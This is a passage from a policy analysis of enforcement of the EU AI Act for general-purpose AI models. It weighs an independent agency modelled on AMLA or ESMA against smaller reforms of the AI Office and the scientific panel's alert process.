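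Legislators have since adopted the Omnibus without changing the duties of GPAI providers, which slightly weakens the argument from instability. The dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing supports that argument, since a court ruling or a new incident could easily lead to further amendments. The brief was published before the attack on Hugging Face and before the Commission could fine model providers.

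The argument from expertise is a less persuasive reason to keep all enforcement inside the Commission. Officials drafting a new law need to know what the engineers have learned, but the engineers do not have to report to the same Commissioner. The law could require the Commission to consult the agency and publish the agency's advice. The EU's financial agencies already have considerable influence over technical standards in their field.

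### What EU law lets an agency do

EU law also limits the powers that legislators can give a new agency. The main limit is the Meroni doctrine, named after an Italian steel company that challenged charges connected with a scrap metal fund. The Commission's forerunner had allowed outside bodies to run the fund. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that such bodies could receive clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion to make policy.

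The Court relaxed this rule in 2014 in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency whose work includes supervising credit rating agencies. The UK challenged ESMA's emergency power to ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The Court upheld the power. According to Bruegel, the Court accepted that an agency may use some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and specific conditions that courts can review, especially where the work requires technical expertise.

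The newest precedent is the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU established in 2024. It will directly supervise 40 complex cross-border financial groups and can issue binding decisions and impose fines. By creating it, EU legislators showed that they believe they can delegate such powers, though only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the delegation is lawful.

ESMA and AMLA protect their leaders in similar ways but differ in who takes the decisions. At ESMA, the heads of the national regulators decide on breaches and fines after an independent officer has investigated. At AMLA, a chair and five independent full-time members decide. The Commission proposes candidates for chair, the Parliament scrutinises them and the Council appoints one. The chair can lose the job only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting its requirements. AMLA's model seems better for AI,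 because an ESMA-style board would give the French regulator a vote on Mistral and the Irish regulator a vote on American companies based in Dublin.

Bruegel considers the AI Act less exposed to a Meroni challenge than the DMA because the Act mostly regulates products, and checking products against standards takes little discretion. This is true of many rules in the Act, but less so of those on systemic risk. The brief concedes in a footnote that the duty to reduce such risks can require discretion, and elsewhere it lists the designation of GPAI models among the Commission's most discretionary powers.

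A cautious legislator would therefore probably let an agency request information, test models and establish breaches, but leave designation to the Commission, much as Bruegel suggests for the DSA. The agency could also set fines under clear criteria. This would remove several opportunities for political influence, but the Commission would still control the compute threshold and could refuse to designate a capable model just below it, even after an alert from the scientific panel.

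### Accountability, cost and delay

The features that protect an agency from improper pressure also make it harder to correct. The Parliament has some power over a Commissioner, but it could do much less about an agency chair who had simply made poor decisions. The courts would still review the agency's decisions, but mainly for legality, not for whether withdrawing a model was worth the disruption to the companies that use it.

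Politicians may also find an unaccountable agency convenient. Bruegel notes that agencies can act as "lightning rods" that protect elected officials from blame for unpopular choices. If an agency withdrew a model that thousands of businesses relied on, the Commissioner could truthfully say that she played no part in the decision. This would be tolerable if the agency were applying a clear rule, but less so if it had to weigh a small risk of catastrophe against large economic losses.

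The EU avoids part of this problem in food safety. The European Food Safety Authority assesses risks and publishes its opinions, while the Commission and national governments usually decide what companies may sell. A similar body for AI could publish a finding that a model helps amateurs mount cyberattacks, and the Commission would then have to defend any decision not to act. Such a body would raise fewer Meroni problems because its findings would not bind anyone. It would resemble the Office that the Parliament wanted in 2023, but with engineers and access to the models.

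An agency that both supervises and decides would be expensive, perhaps mainly because it would need its own recruitment, legal and security departments, which the AI Office shares with the rest of the Commission. It might not need many more specialists than the Office. AMLA expects to employ slightly more than 400 people for its 40 groups, about half of them in direct supervision. Bruegel uses this to estimate that a DSA agency would need 200 to 250 staff for the 21 platforms and search engines it counts. The same ratio gives roughly 95 to 120 people for the ten or so developers of the most advanced AI models. The AI Office's two enforcement units should have about 110 once the planned posts are filled. The comparison is rough, since the Office also supervises smaller developers and AI systems.

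The agency would also have to persuade the specialists to move. The EU set up its chemicals agency partly by moving experts from the Commission's science service to Finland. Basing the new agency in Brussels may be less of a problem, but governments compete to host EU agencies, and in 2024 France asked to host part of the AI Office. An engineer on a temporary contract might prefer to join an AI company rather than move to another country, and the EU could lose people it has spent years trying to hire.

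The Act's timetable for considering an agency is slow. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it needs more powers and resources. By 2 August 2029 the Commission must publish a report on whether an EU agency may be needed, and it must revisit the question by August 2031. If the Commission proposed an agency in August 2029, legislators took two years to agree, and setting it up took another three or four years, the agency would be ready in 2034 or 2035.

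The Commission would be assessing whether to give up its own powers, so its conclusion would deserve some suspicion. It must take into account the positions of the Parliament, the governments and the AI Board, but does not have to follow them. Some governments have also shown interest in reform. According to a Bruegel brief, ministers from 13 EU countries discussed a single digital regulator at a meeting in October 2025. However, the brief describes governments as more reluctant than the Parliament to create independent enforcement agencies.

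### Smaller reforms

Some changes could make the AI Office and the panel more independent without a new agency. The simplest is to require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert and to prevent it from repeatedly restarting the deadline. The Office would have two weeks to answer, with one extension if something was missing, and would then have to send the panel a reasoned decision. The Commission could probably add this to its implementing regulation on the panel, with the member states' approval, without amending the Act.

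Such a duty has precedents. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's Omnibus already gives national authorities a similar right to reasons when they ask the Office to act on an AI system. The Parliament's 2023 text would have required the Commission to explain its reasons to the independent Office whenever it rejected the Office's opinion on certain technical specifications. There is no publicly known proposal for exactly this rule for alerts. The Future of Life Institute came closest when it asked the Commission to publish a summary of each decision on an alert.

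A duty to investigate would be harder to pass than a duty to explain, which leaves the Commission free to decide whether to investigate. During the Omnibus negotiations, a first Council draft required the Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a breach involving an AI system. The second draft only allowed it to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, and the final law keeps that discretion. Governments that rejected automatic investigations based on the Office's own suspicion are unlikely to accept them based on the panel's.

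Automatic publication would let outsiders judge the explanation. The Future of Life Institute proposed publishing alerts without identifying the model or provider, but readers could often guess both because few companies make the most advanced models. Delaying publication and removing dangerous details and trade secrets would be better. For example, the secretariat could publish an alert and the Office's answer when the Office closes the case, or after six months if the case is still open. The Omnibus already requires the Office to publish its decisions on AI systems with the companies' names, so publication is compatible with enforcement.

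The panel would also benefit from a secretariat outside the Office. Some of the people who now organise the panel's work and manage its members' conflicts of interest belong to the Office, which receives the panel's warnings. EU data protection law offers a cheap model. The European Data Protection Supervisor employs the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board, but the secretariat takes instructions only from the Board's chair. The panel's secretariat could stay on the Commission's payroll under a similar rule. This would give members more control over their procedures, though the Commission would still appoint them and decide which tasks to pay for. There is no known public proposal to apply this model to the panel.

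The last reform is a protected budget. According to the European Parliament, during the Omnibus negotiations its members proposed giving the AI Office adequate money, staff and equipment. The final law requires this only in general terms. The same members wanted the Office to promote innovation and competitiveness when it implements and enforces the Act, so the Parliament does not always favour a stricter separation between promotion and enforcement.

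Fees could protect the budget better. AMLA and ESMA charge the companies they supervise, and under the DSA the Commission charges very large platforms and search engines an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee for GPAI providers. Bruegel points out this gap but does not propose a fee. Copying the DSA's cap would be a mistake, because an AI developer that spends heavily and makes a loss would pay nothing. A fee based on turnover or training compute would be more reliable.

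The Omnibus lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems under its supervision. This is a poor substitute for a regular fee because the Office gets the money only after it finds a breach. The money doesn't cover work that clears a company, and the arrangement gives the Office a small financial reason to find against companies.

| Reform | Who has proposed it | Present position |
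|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer to every alert by a firm deadline | No known proposer; the Future of Life Institute sought published summaries of decisions | Two-week deadline that can restart, no duty to give reasons |
| Automatic publication of alerts | Future of Life Institute, without naming the model or provider | No clear duty to publish |
| Secretariat outside the AI Office | No known proposer | The Office and the Commission's science service provide it |
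| Adequate resources for the Office | Members of the European Parliament | In force since July 2026, without a guaranteed amount |
| Annual fee on GPAI providers | No known proposer | Does not exist |

The first two reforms would be useful even if the EU later created an independent agency. The agency would be under less political pressure than the Commission to ignore a warning, but it could still ignore one, perhaps because its staff were overworked or embarrassed to have missed the problem. Outsiders would still need to see the warning and the agency's answer to know whether it had made a mistake.
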